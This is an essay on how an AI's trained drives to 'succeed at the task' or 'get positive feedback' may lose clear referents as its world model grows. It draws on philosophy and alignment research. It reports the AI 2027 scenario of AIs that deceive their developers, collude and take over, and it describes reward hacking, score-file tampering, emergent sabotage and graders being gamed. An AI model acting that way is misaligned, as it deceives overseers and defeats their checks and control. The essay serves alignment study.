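# Ontological crises in drives that an AI learned during training

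## The AI 2027 story and the idea of an ontological crisis

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent learns that the world is not made up of the things it thought it was, and can no longer tell what would count as getting what it wants. The term comes from research on artificial agents, though people experience milder forms. Developers train AI systems by setting them tasks and grading the results, which may give a system drives of its own, such as succeeding at the task or getting positive feedback. Those drives depend on seeing the world in terms of tasks and graders. If the system later understands the world in quite different terms, it may find that "the task" fits several things, or nothing in particular.

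### World models, drives and what they are about

A *world model* is an agent's internal picture of how the world works, which it uses to predict and plan. Someone who knows a city well can predict that the bridge will be jammed at five and plan another way home. The *ontology* of a world model is the kinds of things and states that it represents. An underground map of a city shows stations, lines and interchanges, while a street map of the same city shows roads and buildings. Both maps can be accurate, but the aim "change trains only once" has a clear meaning only on the underground map.

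A *drive* is a learned tendency to bring something about. For example, a dog that gets scraps at dinner learns to turn up at dinner. Drives need not form one consistent goal, since a person can want both to lose weight and to finish the cake. The *referent* of a drive, or of a concept, is the thing in the world that it is about. When a child asks for the blue cup, the referent is a particular cup. If that cup broke yesterday and a parent has bought two new blue ones, the child's words still make sense but no longer refer to a particular cup.

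*Re-grounding* means giving a drive a definite referent in a new ontology, by whatever process. For example, an amateur astronomer who grew up with nine planets might set out to see every one of them through a telescope. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, and the next year the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded both Eris and Pluto. The astronomer still wants to see every planet, but now has to choose which bodies to count. They could be the eight remaining planets, the nine on the old list, or every body orbiting the sun that is massive enough to be round, a list that keeps growing. No further observation will show which to choose. Two friends who began with the same list could choose differently without either making a mistake.

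The LessWrong article *ontology identification* works through a case of this kind for a machine. Designers who know about atoms, but not about what is inside them, build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the AI's world model treats a carbon atom as a basic object with no parts. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its best model of the world now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic carbon atoms to count. The common-sense repair is to define carbon as whatever has six protons in its nucleus. This still involves a choice about whether to count diamond made from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old goal doesn't settle this because the old ontology had no neutrons in it. The article compares this to the question of how much people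 should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind and lack others. Facts about brains help people answer that question but don't settle it.

### De Blanc's definition

The problem takes its name from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). De Blanc writes an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. If *O*₀ is the set of states that the agent's old ontology recognises, the goal is a function *U* from *O*₀ to the real numbers. When the agent comes to believe that a different ontology, *O*₁, describes its surroundings better, it needs to evaluate the states in *O*₁, but *U* is defined only for those in *O*₀. De Blanc writes that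 the original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan towards the goal.

His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a set temperature. In its world model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, and the temperature determines how desirable a state is, so the agent can rank any state by how its atoms move. Its designers then replace the classical ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and which may not refer to atoms at all. Because the agent judged states by the movement of atoms, it may now predict the world better than before but have no way to tell which of the states it predicts are desirable.

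*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that people adapt easily to a new ontology because human values are not defined at the lowest level of description. We care about things like tables and chairs, and we keep those concepts when our theories of matter change. De Blanc's agent had trouble because its goal was defined in terms of atoms, which the new physics replaced. A new ontology therefore causes a crisis only if it changes the concepts that define the agent's goal. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI's drives, since "task" and "feedback" are also high-level concepts, but less so if the AI's understanding of tasks and feedback is itself what changes.

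De Blanc also describes avoiding the crisis by defining the goal purely over the agent's own inputs. The set of inputs the agent could receive stays the same whatever it learns about the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel, has a goal of this kind. De Blanc rejects the idea because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. A learned drive to get positive feedback would avoid the crisis only if it were about the signal itself, and not about the approval or good work that the signal was supposed to track.

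De Blanc's agent also differs from an AI with learned drives in how it gets its goals. De Blanc imagines a programmer who understands the agent's first ontology, writes its utility function by hand, and can arrange, before switching the agent on, for the function to be translated into other ontologies. His paper proposes an algorithm for this translation. A learned drive instead forms during training, in whatever ontology the AI has at the time, and the developers may be unable to read the drive or the ontology.

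### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story about AIs with drives of this sort. It describes, month by month, a race to build AI that is better than people at every kind of thinking. The leading American company is called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is called DeepCent, both invented names. The plot splits into branches in the autumn of 2027. In the race ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues found more plausible, OpenBrain presses on despite signs that its best system is working against it.

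That system is Agent-4. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, but most of Agent-4's training consists of succeeding at long, difficult tasks, and it develops a set of drives from this training. AI 2027 explains earlier in the story that an agent is more likely to complete a task it understands clearly, so training it to complete tasks also teaches it a drive to understand them clearly. By September 2027 Agent-4 has many drives, including drives to write code that works, find problems quickly, use computing power carefully, gain knowledge and gain power. AI 2027 calls the whole set a "complicated mess", with the drives balanced against each other.

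Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of to the specification. For the first time, it faces the question of which of its preferences are its real goals, and which are urges it would not endorse or only means to something else. Agent-4 leaves most of this question open. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that the collective of Agent-4 copies can keep growing and flourishing in whatever ways it wants.

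In note 4 to its race ending, AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al.) distinguishes Agent-4's goals from Agent-5's. Agent-4 has a tangle of drives, heuristics and ideals, oriented around continuing to do what it did a lot of in training: research, coding and maths problems, impressing automated evaluation systems, and strengthening the collective. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a single, simpler goal because it expects this to help it pursue its own complicated goals, about which it still has much philosophy and "soul-searching" to do. Several of the activities Agent-4 wants to continue, most plainly impressing automated evaluation systems, depend on *training-era concepts*, which are concepts that were useful to the AI in its training environments, such as task, grader, feedback and success.

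China's DeepCent-2, an AI mildly better than humans, enters the story in early 2028. Its goals are also misaligned, meaning not what its developers intended, and are "somewhat different" from Agent-5's. The two AIs may share some ancestry, since Chinese spies stole an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2, and DeepCent trained it further before having to develop its own models. It is unclear from the story how much of Agent-2 remains in DeepCent-2. The two AIs make a deal at the humans' expense. In 2029 their governments agree to a *merger*, in which one successor built to serve a compromise replaces both AIs. This successor, Consensus-1, serves the two AIs, though the public believes it will serve America and China. It kills almost everyone in 2030. By 2035 it has remade the surface of the Earth into Agent-4's version of utopia, full of datacentres and laboratories and staffed in part by human-like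 creatures bred to approve of everything.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write in note 33 that the Chinese counterpart of Agent-4 also has a place in this utopia and may have somewhat different goals or drives, but they did not go into details "because it didn't seem important".

### What the story leaves open

In the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 does not know which of its goals are the real ones. For its utopia to exist eight years later, Agent-4 or one of its successors must have decided what Agent-4's drives were for. The Chinese AI's drives must have been interpreted too. AI 2027 does not explain how either set of drives was reinterpreted.

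One passage in AI 2027 comes close to describing an ontological crisis. In November 2027, Agent-4 comes to understand its own cognition and untangles its circuits, much as a software engineer cleans up bad code, and the result is Agent-5. But an AI with cleaner circuits can still have a drive whose referent is as vague as before. Agent-5's single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 to flourish as it wishes. This doesn't solve the problem, because the goal depends on what Agent-4 wishes, which nobody has settled.

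Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described the process further in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. He said the team pictured an AI with several competing drives that becomes capable enough to reflect on them and asks how to reconcile them or fit them into an overall framework, much as people do when they take up philosophy. Weighing drives against each other in this way is separate from re-grounding them. An AI might decide that impressing evaluators matters exactly as much to it as gaining knowledge, and still not know what counts as an evaluator once the automated graders from its training are gone.

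*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures, and the team behind it is especially unsure about this part. In *AI Goals Forecast*, the supplement that lays out the options, Kokotajlo (2025) calls the team "extremely uncertain" about what goals such AIs would have. Three team members estimated the probability that the pursuit of reward or reinforcement would feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. Kokotajlo said 50%, Lifland 20% and Thomas Larsen 5%. For *proxy goals*, which went with reward in training but weren't what the developers intended, together with generally useful aims such as knowledge and power, their figures were 50%, 50% and 80%. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled giving the particular goals depicted in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The story is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would want. It is useful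 here because it describes two AIs with unsettled drives that are about to merge, which raises two questions that would still matter even if all its dates and named drives turned out wrong.

It is unclear how a drive gets a new referent when the concepts that framed it stop fitting the world. Something about the drive itself might determine the new referent, or the AI's later reasoning might, or it might be accidental. Kokotajlo leans somewhat towards accident for situations very unlike any in training. He thinks an agent will probably try to extend its goals to them, but the result may be random or depend on the path taken.

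If he is right, it becomes important to know whether two AIs from different *training runs*, each with its own data, tasks, graders and random seed, would choose the same referent for what had looked like the same drive. If they would, AI 2027 lost little by leaving the Chinese AI's drives blank. Otherwise, two AIs that agree to a compromise before their soul-searching are bargaining over goals that neither can yet state, and that may turn out to be further apart than they looked. Lifland did not claim to know which is true, but when asked about a world with several misaligned AIs, he told AXRP that they could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were.

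## What "succeed at the task" and "get positive feedback" refer to during training

If an AI has to find a new referent for a drive, the drive presumably had an old one, but it is hard to say what that was for drives like Agent-4's. Several events happened together whenever training went well, and the AI would have received the same scores whichever of them the drive was about.

### How a score changes a network

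In *reinforcement learning*, an AI attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a language model, a round of training goes roughly like this. The model gets a task and writes several attempts at it, with some randomness so that they differ. The grader gives each attempt a number, the *reward*. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that task and then changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the simplest version, the change after an attempt *τ* is

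Δ*θ* = *α* (*R*(*τ*) − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*τ*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *R*(*τ*) is the reward, *b* is the average reward, and *α* is a small number that sets the step size. *π*(*τ*) is the probability that the model produces attempt *τ*, and ∇ log *π*(*τ*) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which three earn 1 and five earn 0, so *b* is 0.375. The algorithm moves the weights towards each successful attempt with a multiplier of 0.625, and away from each failure with a multiplier of 0.375.

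The formula uses the reward only as a number, regardless of why the grader gave it. The update strengthens whatever in the network made the successful attempt likely. If a model passed a coding test partly by working out what the user needed and partly by guessing what the tests would check, both habits may get stronger.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led there more likely next time, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts are about reward. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later called this too simple and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that the network may change in various ways to produce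 them. The learned drive is just as undetermined under the corrected account, because the same actions can serve many aims.

Some systems also learn a *value function*, which predicts how much reward a situation will lead to. *Reward Function Design*, a primer on choosing rewards, points out that such a system generally judges a plan by this prediction, since the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the prediction closer to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones, which an AI that invents new plans will often encounter.

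### Five candidates in one coding task

In a training task, a user might ask the model to fix the code that adds sales tax to a shop's invoices. After the model edits the code, the grader runs ten tests on it, and a second model reads it and judges whether it is good work. The training software combines the test results and the judgment into a score, writes the score to a file, and updates the weights. When all goes well, each drive could refer to at least five different things.

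| What happens | "Succeed at the task" could mean | "Get positive feedback" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The result the user wanted | The invoices show the right tax | The user is pleased because the invoices are right |
| The grader's verdict | The code passes all ten tests | The tests report a pass |
| The grader's approval | The reviewing model considers the job done | The reviewing model thinks well of the work |
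| The recorded number | The file shows full marks | A high score appears in the file |
| The weight update | The attempt is one that training reinforces | Training makes the attempt more likely |

The English phrase is only a label that people put on the drive, and training required only that the drive produce attempts that scored well. Some of these readings sound strained in English, since hardly anyone would use "succeed" to mean that a computer changed some weights, but that doesn't rule them out.

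If the model fixes the code, all five things happen. If it instead writes code that recognises the ten test invoices and returns the expected answers, the tests pass and the score may be high. But the shop's real invoices are still wrong, and the reviewing model approves only if it doesn't detect this. A model that fills its code with reassuring comments might get approval for work that fails the tests. If the model can write to the score file, it can give itself full marks without passing a test or getting the reviewing model's approval, and the weight update will follow because the training software reads that file. After the company releases the model and stops training it, a correct fix still gives the user the right invoices, but there is no score file and no weight update.

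*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes an experiment with a gap of this kind. A small language model answers factual questions or says "I don't know". It gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for admitting ignorance, so answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above one half. In some runs the grader is an answer key, and in others it is another language model that never sees the correct answer. The experimenters then recompute the reward using the correct answers. If a grader in this set-up treated a popular myth as true, repeating the myth would earn 1 and contradicting it would earn 0. Over many such questions, a model with a drive to have its answers accepted would score higher than one with a drive to tell the truth, so training would favour the drive for acceptance.

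### The mouse that went to the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal. In a simple video game, an agent drawn as a mouse was trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the experimenters then put the cheese in random places, the mouse could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

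Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In new surroundings, the agent acts capably but appears to pursue a reward *R*′ different from the reward *R* that it trained on. This can happen when *R*′ is correlated with *R* during training, and is more likely when *R*′ is easier to learn. Going to the corner was apparently easier to learn than going to the cheese. Even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

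A variant of the experiment is closer to an ontological crisis. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in the maze, and then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every rewarded object in training had been both yellow and a diagonal line, so the reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal. The agent's fairly consistent preference for colour must therefore have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

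Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* summarises the rule the mouse learned as going to the top-right region and, once there, going to the cheese. But *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examined one of the networks from the original experiment, found that the mouse walked past the cheese to the corner in some mazes and went to the cheese, wherever it was, in others. It concluded that the network pursues more than one goal. Even a network with 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, did not have a single clear referent for its drive.

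Changing the mix of training levels can reduce this problem. In a related game, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze and tested methods that train the agent more on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. These agents were less likely to head for the corner than agents trained on a random mix of levels.

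Both remedies need some training levels where the cheese is away from the corner and the agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese. This is easy in a maze, because the programmer knows where the cheese is. It is much harder for the sales tax code. To teach the model to prefer correct invoices to a passing verdict, developers would have to reward correct invoices in cases where the two differ, but the verdict determines the reward. Better graders can bring the verdict closer to what the user wants, but a drive to satisfy the better grader would still score at least as well as a drive to help the user.

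### Whether reward is the signal or what it reports

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an ideal reasoner would face the same ambiguity however much data it had. They conclude that an agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives can never tell whether that goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal represents.

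Their example, in an account they wrote for The Decoder, is a magic box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can form two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box (call this *B*) and that its reward is the number the camera sees (*C*). As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. By Bayes' rule, then,

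*P*(*B* | data) / *P*(*C* | data) = *P*(*B*) / *P*(*C*)

and the agent ends up exactly as unsure between them as it began, however many rewards it has seen. To learn more it has to run an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward will then be 1 whatever the box shows, because the reward comes through the camera. *C* predicted this and *B* did not. Any experiment that separates the two hypotheses will come out in favour of the camera, so no observation can refute the idea that reward is the signal itself. An agent that reasons in this way has a motive to take control of the signal, which researchers call *wireheading*.

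The argument applies to an agent that treats each reward it receives as conclusive about what its goal is. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a philosophy talk mainly about people and animals, instead describes a mind that treats reward as evidence about a hidden quantity it is trying to increase, much as light on the retina is evidence about an object's distance. A reward that the agent produced itself would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a rational agent would disregard it once it knew the source. Such an agent might still get its goal wrong. If the hidden quantity were healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, learning from the signal would not lead the agent to the right values.

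The two agents could receive identical rewards throughout training but start with different assumptions about what reward is. Cohen and colleagues' result implies that the data would not correct either agent. For a learned drive, the starting assumption, which nobody wrote down, depends on what the network already represented when the rewards began to shape it.

### The argument over reward seeking

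Many researchers once took it almost for granted that a sufficiently capable AI trained by reinforcement would seek reward. Turner's 2022 essay is the main attack on this assumption. It defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner gives the example of an AI that puts rubbish in a bin and whose trainer presses a button each time it does so. The button presses strengthen the AI's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. Later the AI learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should want to press the button, since training strengthened its thoughts about rubbish and not about buttons. The AI might even avoid the button, because pressing it repeatedly would train away its concern for rubbish.

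Turner argues that although training selects for reward, it need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care much more about other things.

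Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that these things do not always coincide with reward. A model that understands the world well will score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so over time training should favour the reward-directed model. In the sales tax example, suppose one of the ten tests mistakenly checks for the wrong tax. A model that cares about correct invoices fails that test, while a model that cares about its score works out which answer will pass and gives it. Lukas Finnveden added that the pressure is strongest if reward always differs slightly from every other plausible goal. For example, an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the raters will like.

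Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, took a position between them. If reward and task completion go together in the agent's first examples, it may come to want either or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. A small advantage in score might not change what the agent wants later, because other features of training can favour a model that scores slightly lower.

Much of the disagreement depends on when the AI learns about reward. Turner's rubbish-collecting AI learns about it late, after acquiring other concerns. A modern language model learns about reinforcement learning from text before its first graded task, so it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner accepts this in a follow-up essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than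 he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously. This concession weakens his original argument considerably, but it does not establish the opposite view, because a model that knows about reward also knows about users, tests and good code, and training can strengthen thoughts about those too.

### Why the same training can produce several motives

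In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioral selection model*. It treats an AI's thinking as a collection of patterns, each with some influence over what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to keep it. To see which motives would do well, one traces how an action affects its score, how the score affects the weight update, and how the update affects the AI's influence after release. Motives that lead to the same actions in training do equally well, so which one the AI ends up with depends on other things, such as how simple each motive is for the network to represent and what the network had learned beforehand.

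The model allows for very different AIs. One could want something on the chain, such as a high score. Another could want something much later, such as power, and score well because it expects high scores to keep it in use. A third could have a jumble of drives, none of which would score well alone but which together produce high scores. Agent-4's "complicated mess" is closest to this third case.

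Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by Mallen, distinguishes several things that a trained AI might want. One AI might want reward for the whole attempt, while another wants only the reward that follows its current action. A third might want to be the model that the company chooses to deploy, and would give up reward for that. Suppose developers announce that they will throw away any attempt in which the model tampered with its score file. A model that wants a high number in the file still has a reason to tamper, but a model that wants to be deployed does not. If developers never create such a case during training, the two models behave identically.

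Kokotajlo also distinguishes wanting to be reinforced from wanting to do the kind of thing that would have been reinforced. The two lead to nearly the same behaviour during training, but to different behaviour once training stops or the AI can edit the code that scores it. A released model that wants reinforcement gains nothing by fixing the invoices unless it expects more training. A model that wants to do what would have been reinforced will keep fixing them, but it has to guess how a grader that no longer exists would have scored tasks it never graded.

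A drive might also attach to something that merely accompanied reward. Kokotajlo imagines an AI trained on thousands of computer games, most with a score on the screen. Years later, someone adds a score counter to its office chat software, and the AI keeps getting distracted by the wish to make the number go up, though it knows the number has nothing to do with its training.

The arguments don't seem to settle much, since Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland worked through the same ones and still differed tenfold over how likely reinforcement was to feature prominently. They agreed more closely that the AI would pursue different goals in different circumstances, rating this 80%, 90% and 80% likely respectively. If so, one of its drives may not have a single referent, because it could be about the user's needs in one setting and the score in another.

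### What recent models seem to pursue

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Turner's follow-up disputes the view, held by many people, that this was evidence that the models wanted reward. A model that hardcodes the answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which is different from trying to control the reward signal. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, but it did so in far less than 1% of trials. One reply to Turner suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want, in a weak sense, to "solve the task", but by a loose standard that counts tampering with the test code as a solution. In the sales tax example, the drive would then be aimed somewhere around the grader's verdict, which lies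 between what the user wanted and the recorded number.

The boundaries are not sharp. In one reported case, an AI that had to make a program run quickly overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The AI tampered with its reward if the timer counts as part of the reward, but it fooled the grader if the timer counts as a source of information for the grader, like a camera. The AI's behaviour fits both descriptions.

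*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) suggests that what a model learns depends on the meaning it attaches to its behaviour as well as on the reward. The researchers taught a model some ways of cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks had rewarded. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Similar cheats earned similar rewards in both cases, but the models ended up with different dispositions. Because the researchers had planted the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment is better evidence about what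 cheating leads to than about how often it arises.

More direct signs of interest in the grader appeared in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without special prompting. Turner's follow-up warns against taking such reasoning at face value. A model that writes about getting a high reward might want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeat what it has read about AIs. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models with flawed rewards learned shortcuts such as altering a score field that the experimenters had left exposed. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the model's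 ordinary performance held steady or improved, so developers who watched only the usual scores would not have noticed the problem.

After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. This fits a drive aimed at the verdict or the number better than one aimed at doing the task as its designers intended, but it does not show whether the target was the verdict or the number. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

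Even a drive that is plainly about the grader doesn't settle what counts as a grader. OpenAI's summary of the research with Apollo uses "grader" for a reward model in training, an automated scorer in testing, or a monitor that watches the AI at work after release. A model that learned to satisfy its reward model will later be watched by a monitor that was absent from its training. Its past rewards are equally consistent with a drive that extends to the monitor and one that doesn't.

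## How a growing world model leaves a drive without a clear referent

An AI with a drive to get positive feedback has no reason to distinguish between approval, a high score and a weight update as long as they always arrive together. Once it understands its training well enough to see that it could have one without the others, it is no longer clear which of them the drive is for. Something similar has happened more than once in physics, where people used a word successfully for generations before learning that it covered two quantities.

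### When one concept turns out to be two

Before Newton, people had a single idea of heaviness, which physicists now separate into mass and weight. An object's mass is how strongly it resists being pushed, and its weight is how strongly gravity pulls on it. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field asks whether "heavier than" used to stand for having more mass or having more weight. On the Earth's surface, more mass almost always means more weight, so the old use of the phrase fits both. But a three-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a one-kilogram rock on Earth and only about half its weight. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the old sense. He also rejects the view that the phrase stood for nothing, because then people would never have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than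 another. He concludes that it "sort of stood for" both relations.

Field had already made this argument about Newton's own concept of mass in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics says that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, and also that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. An object's *rest mass*, *m*, stays the same at any speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum for fast objects. Its *relativistic mass*, *M*, gives the right momentum but grows with the object's speed *v*:

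*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At the speed the Earth travels around the sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses of a one-kilogram object differ by about five millionths of a gram, so nothing in Newton's practice could have favoured one over the other as what he meant by "mass". Michael Devitt summarises the argument in *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), writing that on Field's view Newton's word "partially refers" to both.

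Suppose an agent learned Newtonian physics and wants the steel balls in its care to have as much mass as possible. For years it buys more steel. Then it learns relativity, which distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass. Buying steel increases both, but accelerating the balls increases only their relativistic mass. At 0.6 of the speed of light, √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) is 0.8, so a ball with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. If the goal is about relativistic mass, the agent gains a quarter of a kilogram per ball at that speed, and more at higher speeds. If the goal is about rest mass, it gains nothing and wastes about as much energy on each ball as a five-megaton bomb releases. The agent can know all of this physics and still not know whether to accelerate the balls.

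The agent could follow the many physicists who now use "mass" only for rest mass. Einstein advised against speaking of relativistic mass in a letter, though Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, argues that a misleading English translation has distorted the advice. But physicists choose the quantity that makes their theories clearer, which gives the agent no obvious reason to want that quantity. Even if it chose rest mass, it would have to decide whether to count balls or particles, because heating a ball slightly raises the rest mass of the whole ball without changing that of any particle in it. Later theories may also drop the concept. According to *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026), the foundations of relativistic field theory, which describes the world in terms of fields instead of particles, do not need mass. Rest energy plays a similar enough role to count as a generalised version of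 mass.

"Feedback" can split in the same way. An AI might begin with one concept of being told that it did well, and later distinguish the reviewing model's approval, the number in the score file and the change to its weights. Field's account suggests that the drive would still guide the AI in some cases. If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier, because the claim is true on either reading. Likewise, a correct repair that wins approval, full marks and reinforcement is definitely positive feedback. The drive fails to guide the AI only where the readings conflict, as they do about editing the score file. An AI that can do little except write code will seldom face such a choice, but a more capable one will have many more options, including some it invents.

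Some of these choices are linked, so settling one concept may settle several others. If the AI decides that "the grader" is the reviewing model, then "a pass" has to be that model's approval and not the output of the tests. Field calls this kind of indeterminacy holistic.

It might be hard to detect this problem in an AI's drive by asking the AI. Field discusses an objection from the philosopher Steve Leeds, who allows that other people's words can be indeterminate but denies that one's own can be, since it seems trivially true that "mass" refers to mass. Field replies that this sentence stays true even if "mass" is indeterminate, because "refers" is then indeterminate in a matching way. Similarly, an AI that had not yet distinguished the score from the approval could sincerely say that by "feedback" it means feedback.

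Some philosophers reject indeterminacy altogether. Timothy Williamson argues that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can discover. On this view, "heavier" presumably meant either mass or weight, though we can never know which. Field finds this "beyond belief". The dispute makes little difference to the agent with the steel balls, since a referent it could never discover wouldn't help it decide.

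### When nothing fits the concept

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it. Someone whose ambition was to photograph Vulcan then had no good candidate for what to photograph.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, calls aims of this kind *warrantless goals*. Examples include asking a machine to find your sister when you have no sister, and a machine built in the Middle Ages to get rid of disease by killing witches. The second machine measures its success by the level of disease, so it should eventually detect that killing witches makes no difference. It can then stop targeting witches and keep the goal of reducing disease,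 which is real. A machine whose only goal was to reduce the number of witches would have no other goal to keep.

A trained AI could have a drive like this without anyone intending it. During training, for example, it might be asked to fix a shop's sales tax code by a program that writes practice problems, when no such shop, owner or customer exists. If training gave the AI a drive to satisfy the person who set the task, it may later learn that no person set it. It might transfer the drive to the real shopkeepers it meets after release, but they are not the people it had been trying to please.

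The AI might also reach a point where nobody sets or grades tasks any more, as at the end of *AI 2027*. Unlike Vulcan, the graders did once exist. A person who wants to see a living dodo wants something definite that is no longer available, and an AI that wants its graders' approval could be in the same position. But the AI could build a new grader to approve of it, and it is unclear whether that grader's approval would count as the approval it wanted.

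### When the concept has no verdict on a new case

Biologists formed their concept of a living thing from animals, plants and microbes, which grow, reproduce and turn food into energy. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they have no metabolism of their own and can reproduce only by using the machinery of a cell. In 1935 the chemist Wendell Stanley crystallised one, as one might crystallise salt. A horse was still clearly alive, but the concept didn't settle whether a virus was, because biologists had never needed to decide which of these features a living thing could lack.

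A drive to succeed at tasks may not settle whether a task that the AI sets itself counts. In training, the AI never chose its tasks, their difficulty or what counted as finishing them. Suppose the AI, working alone, decides to reorganise its notes. If a task is anything with a goal and a way to check it, reorganising the notes counts, but so does adding two and two, and the AI could succeed at billions of tasks a second. If a task has to come from somebody else, reorganising the notes doesn't count. Training never rewarded one of these readings over the other, because the case never came up.

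This case is not sharply distinct from a split concept, since Field treats ordinary vagueness, such as whether a moderately wealthy person is "rich", as another form of indeterminacy. In practice, though, an AI that has distinguished approval, score and weight update has a short list of candidates, all of which were present throughout training. For self-set tasks it has to extend the concept to something new, and there may be many ways to do that.

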